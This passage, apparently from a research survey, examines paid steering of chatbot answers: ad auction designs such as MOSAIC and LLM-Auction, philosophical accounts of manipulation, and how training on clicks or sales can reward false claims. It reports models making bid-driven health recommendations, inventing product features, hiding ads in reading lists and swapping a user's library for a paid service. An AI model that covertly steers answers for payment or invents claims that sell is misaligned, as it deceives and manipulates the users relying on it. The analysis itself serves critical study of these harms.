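The sponsor's payment of 0.68 equals the KL penalty from the previous section, which represents the user's loss. But the payment goes to the platform, and the user gets none of it.

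Unlike in an ordinary auction, a company that doesn't bid can end up worse off, because its rivals may shape the answer. Soumalias and colleagues note that an answer full of competitors can have a negative value for an absent company. They also show that no truthful mechanism of this kind can guarantee that every participant benefits. MOSAIC guarantees this only to advertisers with a positive reward for every candidate answer.

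The payments are also meant to keep irrelevant advertisers away. Without an adjustment, every bidder would get the same expected profit, so a seller of internet privacy software would have a reason to join an auction for influence over an answer about music lessons. The adjusted payments tie each advertiser's profit more closely to what it contributes. In the experiments, the correlation between profit and contribution was 0.8 with the adjustment and 0.4 without it.

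### The music-lesson experiment

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 questions with 25 random seeds each, for a total of 1,250 runs. Each question had two invented advertisers, τ was 1, and the version of Llama 2 had 7 billion parameters. Four candidates generated with the instruction to mention the advertisers brought the answers closer to the target distribution than 20 generated without it. Without the instruction, the advertisers gained nothing from the auction. With 20 candidates and the instruction, the answers came close to the researchers' estimate of the ideal. The estimate is indirect because sampling from the ideal distribution would require training a separate model for every question. The process took about as much computing as five ordinary answers.

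One question was how to learn a musical instrument online. Without the instruction, the answer began with advice to practise regularly and find a good teacher. With the instruction, it began with online lessons from one advertiser, MusicMastery, and then turned to learning tools from the other, InstaTune. It credited InstaTune with apps, software and games, although the platform had described the company only as selling "musical instruments and learning aids". It also credited MusicMastery with group classes, which were not in that company's description. The companies are fictitious, but a real platform would have published product claims that no advertiser had made.

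These results support the claim that MOSAIC reaches its target with little computation. They provide less evidence about whether the target is good, because at these settings the target gives the reference model the negative exponent derived in the previous section.

### LLM-Auction: training a model to respond to bids

Zhao and colleagues object to MOSAIC because writing 20 candidates for every question takes a lot of computation for a busy service. Their own design, LLM-Auction, moves the work into training so that the finished model writes a single answer. They published it in December 2025 and have since revised it.

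When a question arrives, the model's prompt contains the question, a profile of the user, and a list of candidate ads with their bids. An untrained model can read the bids but has no particular tendency to act on them. Training teaches it to favour the ads that will earn the most. This differs from storing a preference for one brand in the model's parameters, because the sponsors' names and bids still arrive with each question. What training stores is a general habit of favouring high bidders. It proceeds in a cycle:

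1. The current model answers questions, and users click on some of the ads.
2. The platform fits a click predictor to those clicks. It estimates the chance of a click from the question, the user, the ad and the full text of the answer.
3. The model writes five new answers to each training question, with newly drawn bids in the prompt.
4. A formula scores the five answers. The best one becomes the preferred answer, and those more than 10 points behind become rejected ones.
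5. The platform runs DPO on these pairs and starts again with the updated model.

The score adds up each ad's bid times its predicted chance of a click. It then subtracts 10 times the square of the number of ads, and another 500 if an ad breaks the required format. Those two deductions are the entire user term. The first ad lowers the score by 10 points and the second by another 30, so a second ad with a bid of 60 and a 50 percent chance of a click breaks even. Zhao and colleagues call this reward too coarse for real use and suggest adding measures of accuracy, bias and trust. As the previous section explained, each round of DPO limits the model's change relative only to the previous round's model.

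The users in the experiment were simulated. Zhao and colleagues had a language model invent 15,000 questions for 3,000 made-up user profiles, and paired them with 100 real ads from an online shopping platform. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote the answers and, in a separate role, decided which ads to click. The researchers instructed it to prefer clicking ads that blend in with the answer, so training for clicks partly rewarded blending in.

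| System | Revenue per query | Ads clicked | Ads per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.37 | 44% | 4.42 |
| Auction that picks ads before writing | 82.15 | 44% | 2.98 |
| MOSAIC | 106.56 | 55% | 3.33 |
| LLM-Auction | 170.86 | 76% | 2.44 |

The trained model earned 60 percent more than MOSAIC while showing fewer ads. The simulated users clicked a larger share of its ads, and the average price of a click was 92, compared with 58 for MOSAIC. Bids during training were spread evenly from 1 to 100, so an average of 92 means the clicked ads came mostly from the top bidders.

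For this comparison, Zhao and colleagues recalculated MOSAIC's revenue as if its advertisers paid their own bids, but held the bids fixed, although advertisers would bid differently under different payment rules. So the 60 percent gap measures how well each system gets high-bidding ads clicked, not what a platform would earn. The clicks also came from a simulated user, which is only a rough substitute for human users. On 703 ad placements, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 75 percent of the time, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement on the usual scale.

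The most important finding for paid steering is that training made the model's answers depend on advertisers' bids. The researchers picked an ad at random, varied its bid from 1 to 100 and left everything else the same. The bid had no meaningful effect on clicks before training, but after three rounds, higher bids consistently brought more clicks.

In one example, a user asked about herbal teas for older people. When the bid was 1 for a product called Progesterone Tea and 41 for an American ginseng tea, the trained model suggested the ginseng tea and called it particularly suitable for autumn and winter. When the bid for Progesterone Tea rose to 100, the model instead recommended that tea as a blend for middle-aged and senior women that supports "endocrine regulation". The bid changed the recommendation even though the question and the two products stayed the same, and each answer gave a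 health reason for its choice.

The trained model was also better at matching ads to questions. When asked for nourishing soups, the untrained model recommended a sofa, with a note that the sofa had nothing to do with food. The trained model recommended a vitamin B12 supplement, which is more relevant but also easier to mistake for part of the advice.

Ads in this system keep a visible marker, so a user could see which product is an ad. The model must copy each ad's title exactly, between two signs and followed by an identification number, and may adapt only the text around it. The marker does not cover the sentences that explain why the product is a good choice. These sentences matter commercially, since revenue fell by 55 percent when the researchers hid the answer's text from the click predictor. The researchers leave ads without these constraints to future work.

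### Honest bids in a trained system

LLM-Auction gives up part of the truthfulness that MOSAIC provides. An advertiser pays what it bid for each click, so it has a reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. A truthful price exists in theory, but calculating it requires a sum over every answer the model could write, and another such sum for each advertiser. MOSAIC avoids this because its sums cover only the M candidates.

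Zhao and colleagues prove a form of truthfulness for advertisers that want as many valuable clicks as possible subject to a minimum return. If a click is worth $4 and the company wants at least $2 back for each dollar spent, the company's best bid is $2. The proof assumes that the model solves the objective exactly, but DPO only approximates the solution, partly because it learns which answer won and not by how much.

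In both designs, advertisers bid on individual answers. A platform could instead sell influence in advance, by training one model on several parties' rewards and charging each party once. Sun and colleagues analyse this kind of sale and show that parties can usually gain by misreporting their preferences when nobody pays, so prices are necessary. Suppose two groups share a model that gives answer A or B equally often before training. The first group values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the second group has the opposite preferences. If both report honestly, and each group and the KL penalty have a weight of 1, the model stays at 50/50. If the first group instead reports that B is worth 0, the model gives answer A 62 percent of the time, and the group's average value under its true preferences rises from 0.75 to 0.81.

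To prevent this, Sun and colleagues extend the VCG payment to training. Each group pays for the loss it causes the others, with the KL penalty included in the calculation. In the example, the first group pays 0.03 if it is honest and 0.12 if it lies, so lying adds 0.09 to its payment, more than the 0.06 it gains. Their experiments with trained language models confirmed that groups can gain by lying and that the payments can prevent this. They also prove that when the reported rewards contain small errors, a group can gain only a little by lying.

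This solution assumes that training finds the best model for the reported rewards, the same assumption that made VCG unsuitable for MOSAIC. It also requires an estimate of how the other groups would have fared without each payer. Producing that estimate directly would mean training one extra model per payer. This would be expensive, but an advertising platform could also use each extra model to see how the system answers without one of its sponsors.

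### Leaving the main model alone

Several designs from 2026 avoid training the main model. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that training ties a model to a fixed catalogue of ads, so the platform has to retrain it whenever the catalogue changes. Advertisers join and leave, and campaigns may be short.

Zhao and colleagues partly answer this objection in their revised paper, where they replaced all 100 ads with new ones without retraining. A variant of their model, trained directly on the simulated clicks instead of on predictions, still earned 169.7 per query, compared with 66.2 for the untrained model. This is what we would expect if the model had learned to respond to bids instead of memorizing brands. The objection is stronger against storing a preference for particular brands in the parameters, because retraining would have to remove it when the contract ends. It also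 partly applies to LLM-Auction, since one round of training took about two hours on 32 processors even for a small model, and a prompt cannot hold thousands of ads.

AdSteer changes the probabilities of words while an unmodified model is writing. The system first finds ads that suit the question and lists their keywords. When the model has written two tokens that match the start of a listed keyword, the system raises the probability of the tokens that complete it. A small trained component sets how strongly and for how long. The keywords include product features such as "noise cancellation" as well as brand names, so payment could affect which qualities an answer stresses. AdSteer is a method for inserting ads and includes no auction.

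Lin and colleagues report that AdSteer's overall scores on a public benchmark were on average 14 percent higher than those of the best competing methods. The largest gain was in trust on product searches, where the competitors scored between 35 and 38 out of 90 and every version of AdSteer scored above 77. A language model read the answers and assigned these scores. In one example, a user asks about a statistical fallacy in politics, and AdSteer places the sponsor, the polling website FiveThirtyEight, in a reading list beside Oxford University Press and the Brookings Institution. A competing method inserts a sentence about the website in the middle of the explanation, where it stands out. The reading list looks more trustworthy, but the high trust scores may partly reflect how well the ad is hidden.

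Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to selling one token at a time in *Token-Level Advertising* and fix the weakness in the original auction. At each step, every advertiser reports how valuable the answer would become after each possible next token. The platform picks an advertiser at random, with higher chances for those that seem to value the answer most, and draws the next token from that advertiser's preferred probabilities. It then updates the chances. When the answer is complete, the platform uses the updated chances to draw one winner, which gets a link in the answer and is the only advertiser that pays.

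A consistency rule helps keep the reports honest. The platform records the value each advertiser has claimed for the text so far, and new reports must agree with it. An advertiser therefore cannot wait for a favourable sentence and then revise its earlier claim. Liu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is best at every step under this rule.

In practice, few advertisers could calculate such reports, so the platform makes them on the advertisers' behalf. It trains an add-on to the model that estimates each advertiser's values from data on how ads perform. This leaves the reference model unchanged, but advertisers' preferences still enter through the training of the add-on. The proof then holds only to the extent that the platform's estimates are right. The single link also omits advertisers that lost the final draw, though they may have chosen many of the words. A platform could provide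 the kind of source tracing that Wu and Bao ask for by recording whose probabilities supplied each token.

In tests on questions about workouts, holidays and cars, with three advertisers for each topic, this auction earned 0.83 per answer and MOSAIC earned 0.53. The auction also scored highest for quality to the user, at 66.5. Answers that the reference model wrote without any advertising influence scored only about 53, presumably because the measure includes how naturally and accurately an answer presents its ads. Because the measure ranks unsponsored answers well below sponsored ones, it can be used to compare ad systems but not to show that advertising leaves users no worse off.

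*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* rejects RLHF and DPO as impractical for advertising that changes with every question, because they make lasting changes to the model's behaviour. Under its design, the platform instead sells changes to the model's internal activity. The platform first finds units in the network whose activity makes a brand more likely to appear. When a company pays, the platform amplifies some of these units while the model writes, without changing the prompt. Amplifying more units makes the recommendation stronger.

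The platform offers each company a menu of amplification strengths and prices, including no amplification for free, and selects the item that is best for the company according to its bid. A company's prices depend on the other companies' bids, not its own, so a false bid cannot lower them and can only lead to a worse choice from the menu. The quality-preserving auctions from the previous section also leave the main model's parameters unchanged.

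For anyone who wants to measure paid steering, the practical difference between these designs is how easily the platform can produce the no-payment baseline.

| Design | What payment changes | How to get the no-payment answer |
|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | The choice among candidate answers | Run the reference model |
| LLM-Auction | The main model's parameters, and the ads in its prompt | Run a saved copy of the original model without the ads |
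| AdSteer | The probabilities of sponsored keywords | Switch off the steering |
| Token-level advertising | Whose probabilities supply each token | Run the reference model |
| Neuron auctions | The activity of units linked to a brand | Switch off the amplification |

The platform needs the unmodified model to run four of the five auctions, so it always has a baseline for comparison. With LLM-Auction, someone has to keep the old model deliberately. Advertiser influence is no more visible to users in the other four, because they see only the finished answer and cannot turn the influence off.

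### Whom truthfulness protects

In these auctions, a "truthful" advertiser is one that accurately reports its own gain from each possible answer to the platform, whether or not the answer is true. Suppose a tea company gains 1 from an accurate description of its tea and 3 from an answer that falsely calls the tea a cure for insomnia. In MOSAIC, the truthful report is 1 and 3. At τ = 1, that report makes the false answer about seven times as likely, relative to the accurate one, as it would be without payment.

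The incentives even discourage a company from acting on its scruples. If the tea company reported a value of 1 for both answers because it did not want to profit from a lie, it would earn less than by reporting the full 3, because the payment rule makes any departure from its real commercial interest unprofitable. Soumalias and colleagues say that advertisers' descriptions should be accurate and easy to verify, but the payments do not ensure this, so a separate check would be needed.

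The truthfulness guarantees do not cover the platform. In MOSAIC, the platform sets τ, generates the candidate answers and calculates what advertisers pay. In the token-level auction, it also writes the advertisers' reports. Advertisers have to trust these calculations, and the proofs assume that the platform follows its own rules.

The user does not take part in the auction, so a guarantee of honest reports cannot protect the user's interests. In the setting of Sun and colleagues, the parties that submit reports will use the trained model themselves, so honest reports help the provider build a model that suits its users. In the advertising auctions, companies report what they would like the user to read. More accurate reports help the platform satisfy the advertisers, but they benefit the user only where the user wants the same answer.

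## When paid influence on an answer is manipulation

Paid steering can harm users or manipulate them, and either can happen without the other. If a chatbot writes "this lender pays us to recommend its loans" and then recommends an expensive loan, the advice is bad, but the user isn't manipulated, because she knows about the payment. A chatbot that recommends running shoes because of a secret payment can manipulate a runner even if the shoes suit her perfectly. Judging the designs in the last two sections therefore requires a definition of manipulation as well as a measure of answer quality.

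### What sets manipulation apart

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves the person no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main proposed definitions. In an especially influential one, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Other philosophers define it as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a bad reason for acting. Others emphasize pressure, such as nagging and guilt trips.

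Some manipulation is open, as when a teenager nags for a new phone, and this is a common objection to the hidden-influence account. But the objection doesn't help to defend secret payments. For chatbots, the bigger problem is that the account seems to cover too much. Users don't notice most of what influences them in an answer, including the order of a list and the friendliness of the tone, and it would be odd to call all of that manipulation. The trickery accounts are narrower because they require the user to be mistaken about something. With a paid answer, the user is mistaken about why they are reading this recommendation and not another one.

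Combining the two accounts gives a workable definition. Paid influence is manipulation when it affects the user's choice because the user mistakenly believes nobody paid for the answer and could not easily find out otherwise.

Suppose again that someone asks which running shoes to buy. A chatbot that gives the weight of each pair provides information. A labelled ad that argues for one pair is open persuasion. If someone arranged for the chatbot to claim falsely that a pair prevents knee injuries, that is deception, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats as a special case of manipulation. If the chatbot favours a brand only because its training texts mention that brand often, it has an unintended bias. An undisclosed paid recommendation can consist entirely of true statements about the shoes and still rely on the buyer's false belief about where it came from.

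A chatbot may not intend anything, which would matter if manipulation required a scheming manipulator. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four features that appear in definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Under its definition, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. A model trained on an advertiser reward therefore has an incentive to influence purchases, although it may not learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues mainly worry about systems that learn to manipulate without their designers wanting it, whereas in paid steering, people at the platform decide to sell influence. These people may not want to mislead anyone, but the philosopher Marcia Baron, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulation does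 not require such a wish, and that it is enough to aim to get people to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it.

An act can be manipulative without causing harm, though harm makes it worse. Most people see something wrong in tricking someone even for their own good. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance, since an interrogator might be justified in tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A more common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something else outweighs or cancels the wrong. A company that manipulates its users could therefore still try to justify doing so.

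### Measuring what payment changes

Before asking whether a payment manipulated someone, we need to know whether it changed anything. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a shift in a system's outputs that serves an identifiable commercial interest, compared with what the system would have produced without the intervention. For a payment, their formula is

influence = P(x | do(payment), u, c) − P(x | do(no payment), u, c)

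where x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences, c is the context, and P is the probability that the product is recommended or chosen. In the running-shoe example from the second section, payment's influence on whether the sponsor appeared was 41 percentage points at τ = 1 and 11 points at τ = 3.

The "do" means that someone sets the condition deliberately rather than observing it. Suppose a model recommends famous brands in 40 percent of its answers and other brands in 10 percent, and most of the brands that buy influence are famous. Comparing paying and non-paying brands would then show a gap of up to 30 points even if the payments had no effect. Comparing the same brand with and without payment avoids this error.

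Payment is only one of the interventions that Qiu and Mei include. A platform can favour its own products without being paid, and outsiders can steer a model without the platform's cooperation, for example by planting text on web pages that the model reads. All of these can produce similar answers, but Qiu and Mei recommend a different remedy for each: disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for platforms that favour themselves, and better security against outsiders.

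They also divide commercial influence into four tiers, according to what the intervention changes.

| Tier | What changes | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product mention | Which product the answer names | A brand of running shoe, or a software library in generated code | Searching the answer for the product |
| 2. Framing | Which category or story the answer stresses | Someone asks about fatigue, and the answer stresses vitamin deficiency over sleep and exercise | Comparison with the no-payment baseline |
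| 3. Redirection of actions | What the user or the system does next | An assistant searches for hotels on one travel site and never opens its competitor | Tracing later actions back to the suggestion |
| 4. Preference shaping | What the user comes to want | Repeated conversations make one brand seem like the normal choice | Following users over a long period |

The way an answer frames a problem can increase sales of a product it never names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who ask about fatigue buy a company's supplement 20 percent of the time if the answer stresses vitamin deficiency and 2 percent of the time if it stresses sleep. Without payment, the model stresses deficiency in 10 percent of its answers, and 3.8 percent of users buy the supplement. If the company pays and the model then stresses deficiency in 60 percent of its answers, 12.8 percent buy it. The influence is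 9 percentage points, but the answers contain no product name that a platform could mark as sponsored.

One answer can contain several tiers. In the herbal-tea example from the previous section, the marked product name belongs to tier 1 and the unmarked health reason to tier 2. Qiu and Mei place most published proposals in tier 1, but they consider designs such as MOSAIC, which combine advertisers' preferences over whole answers, closer to framing.

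An advertiser reward based on sales favours no particular tier, because it is the same whether the user bought because of an accurate comparison, a slanted one or a well-timed link. The period over which the system collects its reward probably matters more. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step but might do so over many. Similarly, a model has little incentive to shape a user's tastes if it is rewarded for one click, but more if it is rewarded for a year of purchases. Qiu and Mei report that direct evidence of any deployed system shaping preferences for commercial ends remains limited.

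### Four cases

Suppose a chatbot recommends running shoes that suit the user and states clearly that the maker paid for the recommendation. Even if the payment has a large influence, such as raising the brand from 10 percent of answers to 60 percent, this is open persuasion because the user knows about the payment and can take it into account. This assumes that the label describes everything the payment did. If the payment also removed a competing pair from the list, a label on the recommended pair would mislead the user.

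In the second case, a borrower asks about loans and gets an accurate description of a sponsor's loan, but the answer omits a suitable loan that costs $5,000 less. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes such output as "not being inaccurate" but hard to falsify, and warns that it can carry hidden commercial influence. If payment caused the omission, and the borrower assumes that the chatbot left out nothing better, the answer is manipulative even though every sentence in it is true. If the model had no data on the cheaper loan, the same text is an ordinary error. To tell which it is, someone would have to check how often the model mentions the cheaper loan when nobody pays. Qiu and Mei add that most existing quality measures catch false statements but not missing alternatives.

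A coding assistant that defaults to a paid library is harder to judge, because the user asked for working code and may never realize that the assistant made a commercial choice. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) begins with an incident in which one of the researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a speech recognition program. The model rewrote the program and replaced a free library with a paid Google service. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and kept the library.

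Zhang and colleagues gave seven models, all now outdated, 17,014 coding prompts and counted whose services appeared in the code. They measured concentration on a scale where 0 means that all providers appear equally often and values near 1 mean that one provider accounts for almost all appearances. The median was 0.80. Nothing in the results indicates that anyone paid. DeepSeek-V2.5, from a Chinese company with no obvious reason to promote Google, used Google's services in 98.6 percent of its speech recognition programs. That looks more like a pattern learned from public code than a commercial arrangement.

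If a company paid for such a default and nobody told the programmers, this would meet the definition of manipulation, because they would assume the assistant had chosen the library on technical grounds. Replacing a library the user had already chosen would be worse, because it would also override the user's decision. Showing a notice such as "this library's maker pays to be our default" next to the code, along with a free alternative, would remove most of the problem.

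In the last case, a model favours famous brands even though nobody paid. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) draws on 19,200 answers that three AI search systems gave to shopping questions in Italy. The systems cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the sample. In a controlled test, the same product page ranked lower under an invented brand name than under its real one. Rewriting the page in a more persuasive style, without changing the facts, made almost no difference.

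Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found an even stronger preference when they gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But when an invented brand had a rating advantage of only about 0.075 stars, the models recommended it half the time. The models seem to use a familiar name mainly to break ties, which would also explain why rewriting a page without adding new facts had so little effect in the Italian study.

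By Qiu and Mei's definition, this preference is part of the baseline and involves no commercial influence unless someone intervened to create it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) nevertheless lists undisclosed "brand favoritism" as a dark pattern, its term for a manipulative design, whether biased training data or a commercial aim causes it. That seems too broad, because a preference that nobody arranged is a bias, not manipulation. Monaco and colleagues note that established brands often have better quality control, so the preference may even suit users. The case is less clear if a company discovers the bias, profits from it and leaves it alone. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence by someone who does not care whether it gives people good reasons, and by that definition the company's neglect could count as manipulation.

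Outsiders can find it hard to tell these cases apart. In March 2026 a developer found that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had corrected typos in a proposed code change and added a linked tip about starting Copilot tasks from an app called Raycast. heise online reported that the tips clearly looked like advertising and that GitHub switched them off after protests. Raycast's developers denied any advertising deal, according to Windows Latest (2026), and Microsoft said that a bug had put existing product tips in the wrong place. If these accounts are right, nobody paid for the tip, but it still promoted Microsoft's own product.

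### The argument that paid steering manipulates

The case against undisclosed paid steering through training has five premises:

1. Users believe that a chatbot chose its answer on the merits.
2. Training on an advertiser reward makes the answer depend on payment.
3. Users cannot see this dependence or correct for it.
4. Nobody else reliably checks it for them.
5. Influence that works through such a mistaken belief is manipulative.

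If all five premises are true, a chatbot trained this way manipulates the users whose choices it changes. The first four premises are empirical, and the fifth is about what counts as manipulation. The argument is about a design and is not evidence that any chatbot is trained this way.

Users' beliefs about chatbots probably vary a lot. Wu and Bao cite research in which users implicitly trusted chatbots' output as objective. But *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, on Schneier on Security, reports widespread speculation among ChatGPT's users that its answers already contain paid placements. Users' beliefs also depend on the product. Shoppers who ask a retailer's own chatbot for advice presumably expect it to recommend what the retailer sells.

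The formula in the second section and the simulated auction, in which a higher bid changed the recommended tea, both support the claim that payment changes the answer. The argument would apply equally to a platform that secretly lets advertisers influence the choice among candidate answers without training its model, since training mainly makes the influence harder to check.

Users could fail to correct for payment because they don't notice it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that most participants missed the promotion in its experiments, which used models instructed to promote rather than trained to. But even users who know that sponsors pay can't tell which recommendations the payment caused. In the running-shoe example at τ = 1, payment raises the share of answers that recommend only the sponsor from 5 percent to 42 percent,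 so about seven in eight of these recommendations exist because of the payment, and the model would have made the rest anyway. Users who distrust all of them also lose the good advice.

The fourth premise is necessary because people reasonably trust many things that they can't inspect. Diners, for example, rely on a health inspector to check the kitchen. If an independent auditor regularly compared a chatbot with its no-payment baseline and published the difference, users could easily find out about the influence, so it would no longer be hidden. Whether such an audit is feasible depends on who has access to the model and whether a copy without the paid influence exists.

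US consumer policy gives some support to the last premise. As *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) notes, the Federal Trade Commission considers advertising deceptive if people cannot identify it as advertising and it misleads them into thinking it is independent or impartial. On this view, an ad for good shoes can deceive people about its source even if everything it says about the shoes is true.

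The last premise applies only if the mistaken belief affects what users choose. If they would choose the same product after learning about the payment, something else persuaded them, such as the quality of the chatbot's case for the product or the lack of alternatives in the answer. Salvi and colleagues found that "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce how often participants chose promoted products. Participants may have overlooked the labels, in which case the argument still holds. Or they may have read the labels and not cared, in which case the influence did not depend on a mistake about payment, and critics would need a different reason to call it manipulation. Experiments on labels therefore test part of this argument as well as a possible remedy.

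### Objections

Advertising pays for chatbots that many people could not otherwise afford. A student who can't pay for a subscription may be much better off with slightly slanted answers than with none. This is a serious argument that the influence is justified, but it doesn't show that the influence isn't manipulative. Anyone making it also has to show that labelled ads next to the answer would not earn enough. Steering may also be an expensive way for users to pay. In the loan example, paid influence raised the borrower's expected extra cost by $2,000, which would buy more than eight years of a subscription at $20 a month. The borrower never sees this price and so can't decide whether the free chatbot is worth it.

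Another objection is that sponsored suggestions can improve the answers. The evidence on famous brands makes this more persuasive. If a new company's shoes are the best choice for 20 percent of runners, but the model recommends them to only 5 percent because it has rarely read about them, a payment that raises their share could correct a bias. But a company's willingness to pay depends on its profit, and an overpriced loan can be very profitable. A useful suggestion would also remain useful if it were labeled as sponsored. Hiding the payment helps the advertiser mainly when users would react differently if they knew about it.

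Users might also consent to paid influence, since a platform could state in its terms that payments may affect its answers. Real consent would defeat the argument's first premise, because a user who has agreed to paid steering no longer believes that the answer was chosen purely on its merits. But it is hard to know what the user agreed to. Carroll and colleagues argue that people cannot consent to an influence that remains covert. A borrower who reads the terms of service does not learn from that sentence that the loan recommendation has moved from 50 to 90 percent in one lender's favour. Consent would be more meaningful if the platform told users which topics are affected and by how much, and let them refuse.

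Wu and Bao propose that users should be able to opt out of commercial influence in general, not only ads based on personal data. If a commercial preference is trained into the model's parameters, the platform would have to keep a second model running without that preference for users who opt out.

Few people call it manipulation when a salesperson on commission recommends a profitable product, but customers know that the salesperson works for the shop, and they discount the praise. A general chatbot that offers to help with whatever the user asks seems closer to a financial adviser who secretly takes commissions from a lender, though a company could change this by presenting its chatbot openly as a sales assistant. The difference matters if, as the philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests, manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Other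 philosophers are less worried about advertising in general. Robert Arrington argues that it very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips has gathered evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. If this also holds for chatbots, the worry is exaggerated, but whether Phillips's evidence carries over to conversations with chatbots is an empirical question.

The most difficult objection is that no model is neutral, so a paid preference would only replace one arbitrary bias with another. Every answer has to put something first, and models favour famous brands and Google's software without any payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of subtle influence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. If a man on his way to a job interview uses the crowding to push a rival candidate out of the door, he isn't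 excused because some bumping was inevitable.

Unlike a model's accidental preference for a famous lender, a paid preference can grow when the lender raises its profit margin, because a more profitable loan justifies a higher bid. But the objection is right about welfare, since a borrower who overpays loses just as much money whether the bias was accidental or paid for. A platform that removed all paid influence could still give worse advice than one that openly sold a little influence and spent the money on correcting its model's other biases.

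## What training on clicks and sales does to a model's honesty

A company that pays to influence a chatbot's answers wants more sales and may not want the chatbot to say anything false. But if false claims sell, a model trained on clicks or sales could learn to make them without being asked. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from simulations. The best-documented commercial case is a model that writes advertisements rather than chatbot answers.

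### Meta's ad-writing model

Meta offers advertisers a tool in which a language model writes variations of their ad text, which they can use, edit or ignore. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model for this tool, AdLlama, on click-through rates. AdLlama does not answer users' questions, and Facebook's users see its text only in ads.

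The training follows the usual RLHF method but uses clicks instead of raters' judgments. Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same picture and target audience. Meta made about 7 million pairs from these texts and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as preferred. It fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of AdLlama's texts, with KL and length penalties. On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with more clicks about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

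Training on even this weak signal changed how often people clicked. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave about 35,000 US advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated well-written ads. AdLlama raised click-through rates by 6.7 percent, from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The 6.7 percent estimate is fairly uncertain, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more ad variations, which suggests they liked its texts better.

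Jiang and colleagues also found over-optimization. The reward kept rising during training, but after some point the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. AdLlama also tended to write longer and longer texts, so Meta added the length penalty. To decide when to stop, the researchers scored the texts with a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked a small number of people to compare them. They then chose a version from before the decline.

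These checks can catch text that has visibly gone wrong. They are less suited to catching a well-written false claim, because a second reward model trained on clicks will also score a false claim highly if it attracts clicks. The field test measured clicks, views and the number of ads, not accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether AdLlama's ads were more or less truthful than the older model's. An advertiser that knows the product must choose each AdLlama text before it runs. A chatbot would lack this safeguard, because nobody at the shoe company would read its answer before the customer does.

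### Why a sale can reward a false claim

Training a chatbot on clicks or sales reinforces whatever produced them. If a customer buys a mattress because of what the chatbot said, the chatbot becomes more likely to say similar things in future, whether it described the mattress accurately or invented a medical benefit. The reward doesn't distinguish between these cases, and neither does LLM-Auction's click-based reward.

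This example uses invented numbers. Someone with back pain asks about a mattress, and each sale earns the maker $100. The model can give an accurate answer (there is little evidence the mattress helps), a vague one (many people with back pain choose it), or a false one (trials have proved it works). The reward is the expected profit in dollars, and τ is 1. The last column is calculated with the formula from the second section.

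| Answer | Customers who buy | Reward | Reference model | After training on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5% | 5 | 90% | 48% |
| Vague | 7% | 7 | 8% | 31% |
| False | 8% | 8 | 2% | 21% |

The false claim persuades only three more customers in every hundred, but the share of answers that contain it rises from 2 to 21 percent. This can happen without anyone at the company or the platform intending it. The maker may not even know, since it sees only that sales have risen.

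The same arithmetic favours honesty when honest answers sell more. If the mattress did relieve back pain, and an accurate summary of the trials persuaded more people than a vague recommendation, training on sales would make the accurate summary more common. If four in ten customers who believed the false claim returned the mattress, only 4.8 percent would buy and keep it, compared with 5 percent for the accurate answer (assuming that those customers all keep theirs). A reward based on lasting sales would then slightly favour the accurate answer. So the theory predicts dishonesty only where false claims bring in more business than true ones over the period that the reward covers. Only experiments can show how often this is the case for real products.

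### Simulated customers and invented features

El and Zou (2025) tested this directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, using 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

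For each training product, the model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read both and chose which product to buy. Each customer had a short biography, and some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate only the pitch that most customers preferred. In the text-feedback method, the model also learns to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. Neither method uses a reward model or a KL penalty, but both make the model more likely to write pitches that sell.

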